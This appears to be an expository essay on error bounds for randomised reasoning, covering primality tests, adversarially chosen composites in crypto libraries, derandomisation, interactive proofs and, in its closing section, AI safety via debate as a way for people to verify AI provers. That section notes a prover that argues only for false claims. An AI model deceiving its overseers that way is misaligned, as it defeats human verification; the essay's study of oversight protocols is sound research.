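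After ten rounds, the error bound for each composite is 4^−10, or one in 1,048,576. The expected number of composites that pass all ten is at most 229,000/1,048,576, about 0.22, compared with 1,000 primes. The probability that a number that passed is composite is therefore at most about one in 4,580. This is low, but about 229 times higher than the "one in a million" that the error bound seems to suggest.

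The next table gives the same upper limit on the probability that a number is composite, after it has passed, for three priors.

| Prior for "prime" | 1 round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 1/230 | 98.3% | 1 in 4,580 | 1 in 4.8 billion |
| 1/1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 49% | 1 in 1.1 million |

A few extra rounds overcome a low prior, since each round that the number passes multiplies the odds in favour of "prime" by at least four. About four rounds offset the odds of 229 to 1 against a random odd number being prime, so it takes fourteen rounds instead of ten to bring the probability that it is composite below one in a million.

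1/230 is a coherent probability for "the number I am about to draw is prime". Once the reasoner has read the digits of N, the only coherent probability is again 0 or 1. In practice people keep using 1/230, on the grounds that the digits mean nothing to someone who can't analyse them.

Trial division can raise the prior. Of all 200-digit numbers, 8 per cent survive division by the 168 primes below 1,000, and these include all the 200-digit primes. If N survives, its prior rises to about one in 37, and passing one round of the test then brings the posterior to at least 10 per cent. The bound of 1/4 still applies because it holds for each composite separately, including those with no small factors.

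### Generating a prime and testing a number are different tasks

Cryptographers often need a large prime but don't care which one, so they draw random odd numbers, run k rounds on each and keep the first that passes them all. *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* (Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues, 1988) discusses the popular belief that the number they keep is composite with probability below 4^−k. Donald Knuth, for instance, had stated in his textbook that if one certified a billion primes this way, with 25 rounds each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than 0.000001. A billion times 4^−25 is just under 0.000001.

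Beauchemin and colleagues agree with Knuth's figure but call this derivation fallacious. For each 200-digit prime it finds, the procedure tests an average of over 200 composites, any of which could pass. If the test erred with probability 1/4 on every composite, the expected number of mistakes among a billion 200-digit numbers accepted as prime would be about 0.0002, over 200 times Knuth's limit.

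The figure is right because most composites are far from the worst case. For 42,799 = 127 · 337, the general bound allows over 10,000 misleading bases, but there are only 880 besides 1 and n − 1. 15,015 = 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 has none besides those two. Beauchemin and colleagues also prove that composites with many misleading bases are easy to factor. Unless n is a power of a prime, at least as many bases reveal a factor as mislead. For example, base 14 reveals a factor of 65 because 14 + 1 = 15 shares the factor 5 with 65.

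Paul Erdős and Carl Pomerance showed in 1986 that the average share of misleading bases falls quickly as numbers get longer. Primes also get rarer, but much more slowly, so the popular belief holds for long enough numbers.

Beauchemin and colleagues use the small average error for the first round only and multiply it by 1/4 for each later round. They can't raise the average error of one round to the power k, because the rounds are independent for any fixed number but not for a randomly drawn one. A randomly drawn composite that has passed once is more likely to be one of the rare composites that pass often.

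Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, turned this into explicit numbers. Suppose the procedure draws uniformly from the odd numbers that are b binary digits (bits) long and runs t rounds on each. For t between 3 and b/9, and b at least 21, the probability that it returns a composite is less than

b^(3/2) · 2^t · t^(−1/2) · 4^(2 − √(tb)).

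For numbers of 664 bits, which have 200 decimal digits, the formula puts the probability that a number is composite after passing three rounds at less than one in 10^20. The calculation from the bound of 1/4, with the same three rounds, can't exclude a probability of 78 per cent. Both results are correct. The formula gives a much smaller figure because it takes into account how the test behaves on typical composites as well as on the worst.

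*Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* completed the proof that the procedure returns a composite with probability at most 4^−t, for every number of rounds t and every length of two bits or more. This confirms the popular belief, but only for numbers that the procedure draws at random. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (Einsele and Paterson, 2023) proved average-case bounds for another common primality test, which previously had only a worst-case bound.

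### Numbers that someone else has chosen

Software libraries adopted these average-case results because they save time. Miller–Rabin needs 40 rounds to keep the error below 2^−80 (about one in 10^24) for every possible input. Random inputs need far fewer rounds, and the number needed falls as the inputs get longer. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when an adversary chooses the input.

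"Prime and Prejudice" describes 2,048-bit composites that the widely used library OpenSSL, in its default configuration, declared prime with probability 1/16, although its documented error rate was below 2^−80. The arithmetic was correct, but OpenSSL took its number of rounds from a table for random inputs. The table gave two rounds, and each of these composites passes a round with probability 1/4, so it passes both with probability 1/16.

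Other libraries did worse because their "random" bases were predictable. GNU GMP started its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed up to 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP recommended. Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL and a JavaScript library drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, and the researchers found composites that passed any number of rounds in these libraries. OpenSSL had applied an average-case guarantee to inputs it didn't cover, but in these five libraries even the worst-case guarantee failed, because it holds only if the adversary can't predict the bases.

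Such inputs do turn up in practice. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret key using a large public prime, which one party often receives from a server. If the "prime" is a suitable composite, an eavesdropper may be able to work out the key. If each composite has a 1 in 16 chance of being accepted and the other side rejects failures silently, a malicious server needs 16 attempts on average. OpenSSL's own key exchange wasn't vulnerable to this because it also requires (p − 1)/2 to be prime, where p is the proposed prime, and the known constructions can't meet both conditions. The network tool socat once shipped with a fixed 1,024-bit number for Diffie–Hellman that wasn't prime, and its maintainers couldn't rule out that someone had planted it.

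Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one round of Miller–Rabin with a Lucas test. Years of searching have found no composite that passes it, but nobody has proved that none exists. Trusting Baillie–PSW therefore means relying on a credence in an unproved mathematical sentence, whereas a theorem bounds the error rate of 40 Miller–Rabin rounds with properly random bases. For an engineer, the credence may well be the better choice, given the test's speed and the lack of a known counterexample. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson instead designed a test whose stated guarantee covers all inputs, so that programmers needn't know where their numbers come from.

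### What one can say about a number of unknown origin

Suppose a stranger gives us a number without saying where it came from, and it passes k rounds. Beauchemin and colleagues consider three things a reasoner might say.

"This number is prime with probability 1 − 4^−k" can make sense if "probability" means credence, so it is too strict to reject it, as some do, because the number is either prime or not. But only someone with a particular prior would have that credence. After one round of the test, "composite with probability at most 1/4" follows from the error bound only if the prior for "prime" was at least 3/7, which is almost a hundred times the share of primes among odd 200-digit numbers.

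The reasoner might instead say "I believe it is prime, and I am wrong at most once in every 4^k such statements." Beauchemin and colleagues reject this too, because the share of wrong statements depends on which numbers people ask about. If someone asks only about composites, the reasoner will rarely make this statement, but it will be wrong every time it does.

They accept, roughly, that either the number is prime or an event has occurred whose probability was at most 4^−k. Statisticians reason the same way when they reject a hypothesis because the data would be very improbable if it were true. The statement requires no prior, and it holds even if a malicious stranger chose the number, provided the coins are fair and the stranger can't predict them.

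The reasoner can also use the bound to update its odds. Whatever the odds on "prime" were before the test, k passes multiply them by at least 4^k. Two people who disagree about the starting odds can agree on this factor, so Halpern and Pucella describe evidence as a function from priors to posteriors. Anyone who still thinks a number more likely composite than prime after ten passes must have started with a prior for "prime" below about one in a million. Such a prior is reasonable if the number came from a known forger, and someone who made the number by multiplying two primes should give "prime" a probability of zero both before and after the test.

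But the factor doesn't give the odds, so without a prior the reasoner can't set a fair price for a bet on the number or say which of two numbers is more likely to be prime. Suppose N is a random odd 200-digit number that has passed ten rounds, and M is a number from a dubious source that has a prior probability of one in a million of being prime and has passed fifteen. M's error bound is about a thousand times smaller than N's. Yet the probability that M is composite may be as high as one in 1,075, while for N it is at most one in 4,580.

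## Which questions can be answered with a guaranteed error rate?

For a single sentence, such as "the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7", there is a method with an error rate of zero that takes almost no time to run. One program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. MacFie concludes that it makes no sense to discuss problems with a single input, because the best output is the truth value.

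Any finite list of sentences has the same defect. For fifty open conjectures, there are 2^50 programs that each print a different fixed list of fifty answers, and one of those lists is entirely correct. Knowing that an accurate method exists is therefore informative only if the class of questions is infinite or too large for anyone to store the answers.

If we ask instead for a proof that a particular program has a low error rate on a single sentence, finding that proof amounts to settling the sentence. A deterministic program errs with probability 0 or 1, so proving any bound below 1 shows that its answer is correct. A program that answers by tossing a fair coin errs with probability exactly 1/2, which is easy to prove but useless. Anyone who proves a bound below 1/2 for a randomised program can settle the sentence by working out which answer the program is more likely to give.

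### Coin tosses do not make undecidable questions decidable

That last step works for whole classes of questions. If a randomised algorithm answers every question in a class correctly with probability above 1/2, a deterministic machine can answer them all without error. The machine simulates the algorithm on every possible sequence of coin tosses, and each run that stops after k tosses adds 2^−k to the total for its answer. Eventually one answer's total passes 1/2, and that answer must be right because the total for a wrong answer stays below 1/2.

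Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a more general theorem in 1956. *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short modern proof. Suppose a machine tosses coins and prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and one particular sequence ω comes out with a positive but possibly tiny probability ε. Let q(w) be the probability that the output starts with the string w.

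1. Choose a fraction r with r < ε < 2r.
2. As one takes longer and longer initial parts of ω, their probabilities fall towards ε. Some initial part w therefore has q(w) < 2r.
3. From w onwards, a deterministic machine looks for a next digit that keeps the probability above r. The correct digit does so, because every initial part of ω has probability at least ε.
4. The other digit can't also do so, because the two probabilities would then add up to more than 2r. The machine can therefore print ω one digit at a time.

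To apply this to questions, let ω be the list of right answers to questions 1, 2 and so on. Amplification can bring the error of a bounded-error method below 1/4 on the first question, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. By the union bound, the method then answers every question correctly with probability at least 1/2, so a deterministic machine can produce ω.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute everything that any mechanical procedure can. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) uses the theorem to answer the objection that a computer making random choices could compute more. Random choices don't extend what a computer can compute, although they may make it much faster. A deterministic machine that follows every sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has to make 2^1000 runs.

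### Provability in arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. No deterministic procedure that always halts can determine which sentences PA proves. The 1956 theorem implies that no randomised procedure can do it with an error probability below 1/2 on every sentence.

The requirement that the procedure halts is essential. A procedure could answer "not provable" at once with probability 0.4, and otherwise search for a proof with no time limit. If the sentence is provable, the procedure is right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4. If the sentence isn't provable, the procedure is right with probability 0.4 and runs forever with probability 0.6. Either way, the right answer is more likely than the wrong one by at least 0.2. But nobody can tell a run that will never end from one that hasn't ended yet, so repeating the procedure doesn't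 settle the question.

The task is still impossible if the procedure only has to be right, with probability at least 3/4, on the sentences that PA proves or refutes, and can give any answer on the rest as long as it halts. Given such a procedure, a deterministic machine could compute the probability of "yes" to within 1/8, then answer "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and otherwise "no". It would halt on every sentence, even where the two answers were equally likely, and it would be right about every sentence that PA settles. No such machine exists, because the provable and refutable sentences of PA are "effectively inseparable", a fact that *The complexity of completions in partial combinatory algebra* (2023) also relies on. In particular, no computable set contains all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones.

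Randomness does help with some tasks that have many acceptable outcomes. Rumyantsev and Shen illustrate this with a customer who buys fireworks one at a time. She can test each one in the shop, which uses it up, or take it home untested. She wins if she finds a dud in the shop or takes home one that works. If she follows a fixed plan and the seller knows it, he can win by making the first dud the one she takes home. But if she picks a random number k from 0 to 99, tests k fireworks and takes the next one home, the seller wins only if the first dud is at position k + 1, which has probability at most 1 per cent. The same strategy lets a randomised machine construct, with positive probability, a function that no computable function bounds. No deterministic machine can construct such a function.

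One might therefore hope that coin flips could help to *complete* PA, which means marking every sentence true or false so that every theorem is marked true and no contradiction follows. There are infinitely many completions, and any of them would do. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes an artificial theory that no algorithm can complete, although choosing one axiom at random from each of an infinite list of pairs completes it with probability 99 per cent.

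For PA, the probability of success is zero. In *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, Bienvenu and Porter (2014) credit this result to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare. They also prove that the probability of marking even the first n sentences acceptably falls to zero as n grows, with a computable bound on how fast. They find this stronger result implicit in work by Levin and Frank Stephan.

The proof constructs a program whose outputs the guesser is unlikely to predict correctly. The program calculates how likely the guesser is to make each combination of predictions about its outputs. As long as the combinations that are still correct have a total probability of at least 2^−k, the program produces another output, choosing the value that the guesser is less likely to have predicted. PA can verify each output, so every completion has to agree with it. Each output reduces the total probability by at least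 2^−(k+1), so after at most 2^(k+1) outputs less than 2^−k is left.

Levin also considers methods that aren't algorithms. Kurt Gödel thought mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms as evident in a way no machine could imitate, and might settle every clear question this way. Levin proves that any completion of PA contains a great deal of information about one specific sequence of digits, and argues that no physical process can create such information. The claim about physical processes is a postulate about the world, so someone with Gödel's view could reject it without making a mathematical error.

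### What a reasoner can do by abstaining

A reasoner that may answer "?" can avoid errors altogether by searching through PA's proofs for a fixed number of steps. It answers "true" if it finds a proof of the sentence, "false" if it finds a proof of the negation, and "?" otherwise. Provided PA's theorems are true, this method never gives a wrong answer. A longer search can change a "?" to "true" or "false", but it never changes a "true" or "false" already given.

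However, the reasoner must abstain on infinitely many theorems. If it abstained on only finitely many, adding a list of them to the program would let it decide provability, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any time limit that can be computed from the sentence, even 2^(2^n) steps for a sentence of n symbols. Some fairly short theorems therefore have no proof short enough to find within the limit. The reasoner answers "?" both to these theorems and to sentences that PA can't settle at all, so its answer doesn't distinguish between them.

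The reasoner also cannot promise a limit on how often it abstains on each theorem. Suppose a randomised method always halted, never called an unprovable sentence provable, and recognised each theorem with probability at least 1 per cent. A deterministic machine could then check whether any of the method's possible coin tosses led to the answer "provable". This would again decide provability, which is impossible. A ZPP algorithm abstains at most half the time on every question, so it can exist only for decidable questions.

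### Decidable questions that may still be too hard

A reasoner with unlimited time can answer any decidable question without error, so for these questions error rates matter only when time is limited. *Satisfiability*, for example, is the question of whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. It belongs to NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. For satisfiability, the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true.

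A proof is also a certificate, so "Does this sentence have a PA proof of at most a million symbols?" is an NP question if we measure running time against the permitted length of the proof. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed how to translate any NP question into a satisfiability question in polynomial time. A fast bounded-error method for satisfiability would therefore let a reasoner find out whether a sentence has a proof of any manageable length, which would remove much of its logical uncertainty. It would still be uncertain about sentences whose only proofs are enormous, which may include the one about the distant digit of pi.

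It is easy to construct a method that is right more than half the time on every formula. Given a formula with 200 variables, the method picks an assignment at random. If the assignment makes the formula true, the method answers "satisfiable". If not, it answers "satisfiable" with probability 1/2 − 2^−202 and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. Even if only one of the 2^200 assignments works, the chance of picking it raises the probability of answering "satisfiable" above 1/2, so the method is right with probability at least 1/2 + 2^−202 on every such formula. But reducing the error to one in a million by majority vote would take around 10^122 runs, whereas checking every assignment takes only about 10^60 steps. BPP therefore requires a fixed margin, such as accepting with probability at least 3/4 when the answer is yes and at most 1/4 when it is no.

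If satisfiability were in BPP, the consequences would go well beyond yes-or-no answers:

- The reasoner could find satisfying assignments. It would set the first variable to true, ask whether the rest is still satisfiable, switch the variable to false if the answer was "no", and continue to the next variable. With an error of at most one in 1,000 per query, all 200 answers would be right with probability at least 80 per cent. It could then check the final assignment directly, so it need never wrongly answer "satisfiable". NP would equal RP.
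- It could find the prime factors of a 200-digit composite by asking "does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" for about 333 values of k. This would defeat cryptography that depends on factoring, and other public-key systems would fall to similar searches.
- It could determine whether a circuit is the smallest one that does its job. This question isn't obviously in NP, because one has to show that every smaller circuit goes wrong on some input. Nevertheless, a fast bounded-error method for NP would extend to it.

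Most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists. Satisfiability is equivalent in this sense to thousands of problems in scheduling, routing, circuit design and other fields, and decades of work have not produced a polynomial-time method for any of them. For general formulas, nobody has even proved a worst-case running time much better than trying all the assignments. Randomness seems unlikely to make such a method possible, since there is good reason to think that BPP equals P, the class of questions that deterministic algorithms settle in polynomial time.

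The doubt is still a credence because, as Brent notes, nobody knows whether NP is contained in BPP. Since BPP includes all of P, a proof that satisfiability lies outside BPP would also prove that P differs from NP, which is an open problem.

### Replacing the coins

*Derandomisation* means turning a randomised algorithm into a deterministic one without making it much slower. The conjecture that this is always possible for bounded-error algorithms is written P = BPP.

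The union bound shows that a single fixed sequence of coin tosses can make Miller–Rabin correct on every 200-digit number. There are fewer than 10^200 such numbers, and 350 rounds of the test err on any one composite with probability at most 4^−350, or about 10^−211. The probability that a random sequence of tosses for 350 rounds causes an error on even one 200-digit number is therefore below one in ten billion. Almost every such sequence works for all of them, and one could publish it and use it forever. But there are too many numbers to verify a particular sequence by trying them all, and longer numbers need a new sequence.

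It would be better to try only a small set of coin sequences. A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a long one that looks random to any fast algorithm. Suppose an algorithm tosses 10,000 coins. If 30-bit seeds were enough, a machine could run the algorithm once for each of the roughly one billion seeds and take the majority answer. The right answer has probability at least 3/4 with real coins, so if the generator changes that probability by less than 1/10, the majority answer is still right. The procedure takes polynomial time if the length of the seed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question.

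In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that such generators exist, and therefore that P = BPP, if some kind of question is hard enough for *circuits*. A circuit is a network of logic gates that handles questions of one length. A deterministic machine must be able to settle the questions in time 2^(cn), where n is the question's length and c is a constant, but circuits that settle them must have size at least 2^(δn), for some constant δ above zero, at all large enough lengths.

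The generator in their proof uses values of the hard function as its pseudorandom bits. If a fast algorithm could distinguish these bits from real coin tosses, one could turn it into a circuit that computes the hard function and is smaller than the hypothesis allows. Most complexity theorists find the hypothesis plausible, and so believe that P = BPP. But proving that specific functions need large circuits has been extremely difficult. Nobody has even ruled out that BPP contains every question that a deterministic machine can settle in exponential time.

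Primality testing is the best-known success. The polynomials (x + 1)^n and x^n + 1 are equal modulo n exactly when n is prime, so testing whether n is prime is a case of identity testing. Multiplying out (x + 1)^n would take far too long, but in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it is enough to compare the remainders of (x + a)^n and x^n + a after division by x^r − 1, for a suitable small r and a limited range of constants a.

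Brent's example is 1,729 = 7 · 13 · 19, a Carmichael number. With r = 5, if 1,729 were prime, the remainder would be x^4 + 1. The actual remainder is 134x^4 + 1,330x^3 + 532x^2 + 1,330x + 134, so 1,729 is composite. The test uses no randomness and relies on no unproved hypothesis, but in practice it is far slower than Miller–Rabin.

Identity testing for general arithmetic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication, still has no known deterministic polynomial-time method. *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* (2025) describes finding one as a long-standing open problem, and explains that such a method would give a deterministic way to factor polynomials in several variables, and vice versa.

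A fast deterministic test is hard to find because, as *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) explains, it would imply one of two lower bounds that nobody has been able to prove. Either some question in NEXP, the version of NP with exponentially long certificates, has no polynomial-size circuits, or the permanent (the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus) has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits.

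Progress has come from restricted kinds of circuit. *Polynomial Identity Testing and Reconstruction for Depth-4 Powering Circuits of High Degree* (2026) treats circuits with four layers of gates, some of which raise their input to a power. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) uses another restricted test to prove circuit lower bounds without unproved assumptions. The test applies to polynomials whose variables are divided into groups, with each term containing one variable from each group. It computes the sum of the squares of the coefficients without multiplying the polynomial out. For 3x − 2y, this sum is 9 + 4 = 13. If the coefficients are whole numbers, the sum is zero only when every coefficient is zero. The paper uses this algorithm instead of the fast test for general circuits that earlier arguments had assumed.

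### When the coins are pseudorandom

Most software gets its random bits from a pseudorandom generator started with a seed, and this changes what the error bound means. Rabin's theorem limits the share of all possible coin sequences that mislead the test about a composite N. With a 128-bit seed, the test can use at most 2^128 sequences, and a large share of those could be misleading without contradicting the theorem.

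"At most one in a million of these seeds mislead ten rounds of the test about N" is itself a mathematical sentence, and it is decidable because one could try every seed. But there are more than 10^38 seeds, so in practice the reasoner is as uncertain about it as about many other sentences that would take too long to check.

Cryptographers have reasons to trust good pseudorandom generators. If someone could find composites on which the test failed unusually often with a generator's output, they could distinguish that output from real coin tosses by running the test with each and comparing the results. Attempts to distinguish the two have failed for the generators in common use. But these failed attempts are evidence for an unproved mathematical assumption, much like the evidence for the Baillie–PSW test.

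Extra rounds can't make up for doubt about that assumption. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.999 that its generator is good enough. Even after a thousand rounds, it can't justify a credence much above 0.999 that the test would expose a given composite, unless it has a separate reason to think the test works with a bad generator. Using random bits from a physical device would replace this assumption with an empirical one.

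The Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem leaves the reasoner in a similar position. We can already write down candidate generators. If the hypothesis about circuits is true, a suitable one turns any bounded-error algorithm into a deterministic one that is never wrong on long enough questions. If the hypothesis is false, the theorem gives no bound on how often the deterministic version errs. A reasoner with access to truly random bits can therefore choose between a proved error rate of one in a million and an error rate of zero that depends on a conjecture.

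## Can an untrusted prover help a weak reasoner answer more?

A weak reasoner can check a satisfying assignment for a large formula without trusting the prover that supplied it, but this only helps when the answer is "yes". Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that shows, for every unsatisfiable formula, that no assignment works. If the reasoner can also toss coins and ask the prover follow-up questions, it can check much more.

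An *interactive proof* is a conversation between a *verifier*, who is the weak reasoner, and a *prover*. The verifier runs in polynomial time and tosses coins. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to get the verifier to accept a claim, possibly by lying. *Completeness* means that a prover who follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept any true claim with high probability, usually at least 2/3 and in many protocols 1. *Soundness* means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim with probability above a limit called the *soundness error*, usually 1/3. Amplification lowers this limit.

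The soundness error bounds the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. This probability is over the verifier's own coin flips, and the bound holds for every false claim and every way of lying. A rejection is less informative, because an incompetent or unhelpful prover may fail to convince the verifier of a true claim.

### Counting satisfying assignments with the sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol* lets a prover convince a verifier of the exact number of assignments that make a formula true. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula "x or y" becomes the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy. This polynomial is 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 for the other three assignments, so its values over the four assignments add up to 3, the number of satisfying assignments. All arithmetic is modulo 17. The protocol also relies on the polynomial's values at points such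 as (5, 7), which aren't assignments.

1. The prover states the total and sends a polynomial in x, which it claims is p(x, 0) + p(x, 1).
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial has degree at most 1 and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total. It then picks a random number r from 0 to 16 and works out the polynomial's value at r.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in y, which it claims is p(r, y). The verifier checks the degree again, and checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the value from step 2.
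4. The verifier picks a random number s, computes p(r, s) itself, and accepts if the second polynomial has the same value at s.

The table shows one run with an honest prover and one with a prover who claims that the count is 4. In both runs the verifier happens to pick r = 5 and s = 7.

| | True claim: 3 | False claim: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
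| Value at r = 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4y | 5 + y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Value at s = 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Verifier's own value of p(5, 7) | 11 | 11 |
| Result | accept | reject |

The true first polynomial, x + 1, gives a total of 3, so a prover who claims 4 has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one of the 17 possible values of r, and the two in the table agree only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the prover's remaining claim would have been true and it could have finished honestly. For any other r, the prover has to defend a false total in the second round, where it avoids detection for at most one value of s. By the union bound, the soundness error is at most 1/17 + 1/17 = 2/17, or about 11.8 per cent. The best cheating strategy succeeds with probability 1/17 + (16/17)(1/17) = 33/289, or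 about 11.4 per cent.

The degree check is essential because a polynomial of degree 16 can take any values at 17 points. Without the check, a cheating prover could send a polynomial that is wrong at x = 1 and right everywhere else, and it would escape detection at least 16 times out of 17.

*ZK Proofs*, a set of lecture slides by Katz, shows that for any number of variables, the soundness error is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the size of the number system. For a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations, the degrees add up to at most 3,000. The size of the number system, which is the modulus, has to exceed 2^200, or two different counts could look the same, as 3 and 20 do modulo 17. With a prime modulus of that size, the soundness error is below one in 10^56. The verifier takes part in 200 short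 rounds and evaluates the polynomial once. Unlike random sampling, this protocol can distinguish a formula with one satisfying assignment from a formula with none.

In the exact protocol, a prover gains no advantage by keeping a false claim close to the truth. This changes when the arithmetic involves rounding. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, lets the verifier tolerate small discrepancies, and the soundness error is then larger for false claims that are closer to the truth.

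### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of questions a machine can settle using memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it runs. PSPACE contains all of NP, exact counting, and questions such as who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. Most complexity theorists believe it is far larger than BPP, though nobody has proved this.

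According to the course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced interactive proofs for counting problems on 13 December 1989. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir announced that IP and PSPACE are the same class. He published the result as *IP = PSPACE* (1992).

One half of the theorem is fairly easy. A machine with polynomial memory can go through the tree of all possible conversations one branch at a time, averaging over the verifier's coin tosses and taking the best option at each of the prover's turns. This gives the highest probability with which any prover could get the claim accepted, which is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false.

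The other half extends sum-check. Every PSPACE question can be restated as whether a formula such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." is true. The prover and verifier turn this formula into arithmetic. If a and b are the values when a variable is set to 0 and 1, "for every" becomes ab and "there is" becomes a + b − ab. Each of these steps can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 200 of them the polynomials would be far too long to send. *Shamir's proof of PSPACE ⊆ IP from sumcheck* describes how to keep the degree low by adding rounds that replace powers such as x³ with x, which doesn't change the values at 0 and 1.

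A weak reasoner can therefore check "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. A prover can convince it that a formula has no satisfying assignment, or that a sentence has no proof of at most a million symbols in Peano arithmetic.

In principle, a prover could help a weak reasoner verify even the distant digit of pi. A machine can compute the digit at position k with memory polynomial in the length of k, so "the digit at position 10^100 is a 7" belongs to a class of PSPACE questions. If the claim is true, a strong enough prover could convince the verifier of it, with a soundness error of one in a million. But the prover would first have to find the digit, which no physical machine could do by any known method.

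In the small example, a verifier that accepts can conclude, as with primality tests, that either the claim is true or an event of probability at most 2/17 has occurred, whatever the prover's motives. Updating the odds on the claim requires an extra assumption. Acceptance multiplies those odds by at least 17/2, but only if the prover would have followed the protocol had the claim been true. If the prover deliberately fails to prove true claims and argues only for false ones, acceptance is evidence that the claim is false.

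### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

One false step among a million can ruin an ordinary proof, and a reader who checks 100 random steps will almost certainly miss it. The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proof"), from the 1990s, shows how to rewrite proofs so that spot checks work.

To support the claim "φ has a proof of at most n symbols", the prover writes down a string of bits whose length is polynomial in n. The verifier randomly chooses a fixed number of positions, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects. If φ has such a proof, a correctly written string always passes, but if φ has none, every string fails with at least a constant probability, say 1/2. Twenty independent checks then bring the soundness error below one in a million. The verifier reads the same number of bits whether n is a thousand or a billion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient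 Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mentions a version that reads only three bits per check.

The string can list values of polynomials that encode the original proof. Different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so an error in a single step of the proof changes most of the string. The prover might also write a string that doesn't come from any such polynomial, and some of the checks test for that. The prover must write the whole string before the verifier chooses which positions to read, because otherwise it could make up each bit to suit the question.

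The check can establish that φ has a short proof, but a failed check doesn't establish that φ is false. It may be true but have no short proof, or the prover may have written a bad string. To convince the verifier that φ is false, the prover needs a short proof of "not φ", which may not exist. An interactive proof could show that φ has no proof of at most n symbols, but this wouldn't show that φ is false, because some true sentences have no proof that short either.

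The PCP theorem also doesn't help the prover find a proof. The prover must first find an ordinary proof, however long that takes, and then rewrite it as a longer string.

### Debates about questions that need human judgement

Some AI safety researchers want to use this model to check the work of AI systems, with a person as the verifier and an AI system as the prover. But many such tasks depend on human judgements, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. Complexity theorists represent these judgements as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing its workings. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem both fail for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle. Sum-check, for example, breaks down because the verifier needs the value of p at points such as (5, 7), but a person can only judge real cases, which correspond to 0s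 and 1s.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover who argues the other side. One of their examples is counting the primes with up to 200 digits. The first prover, Alice, states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is too, and the second prover, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 665 halvings, a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The paper proves that for every question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right verdict if both debaters play optimally.

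In this game, Bob takes the place of the random numbers in sum-check. Barrington and Maciel (2000) make the same comparison in their lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*, saying that a verifier who asks random questions can establish exactly as much as one who is a clever opponent. The judge needs no random numbers, but the guarantee now depends on how well the debaters play. Irving and colleagues based the practical case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

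Optimal play in a debate may take unlimited computing power, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time and wins even against an opponent with unlimited power. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the full argument.

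People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treated judgements as random. In this setting, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 691 independent debates brings the probability of error below one in a million. The result requires that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for a constant K. The number of human answers the judge needs grows as K². With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs roughly 20 million answers for a single disputed step when K = 1, a number that is constant but not yet practical.

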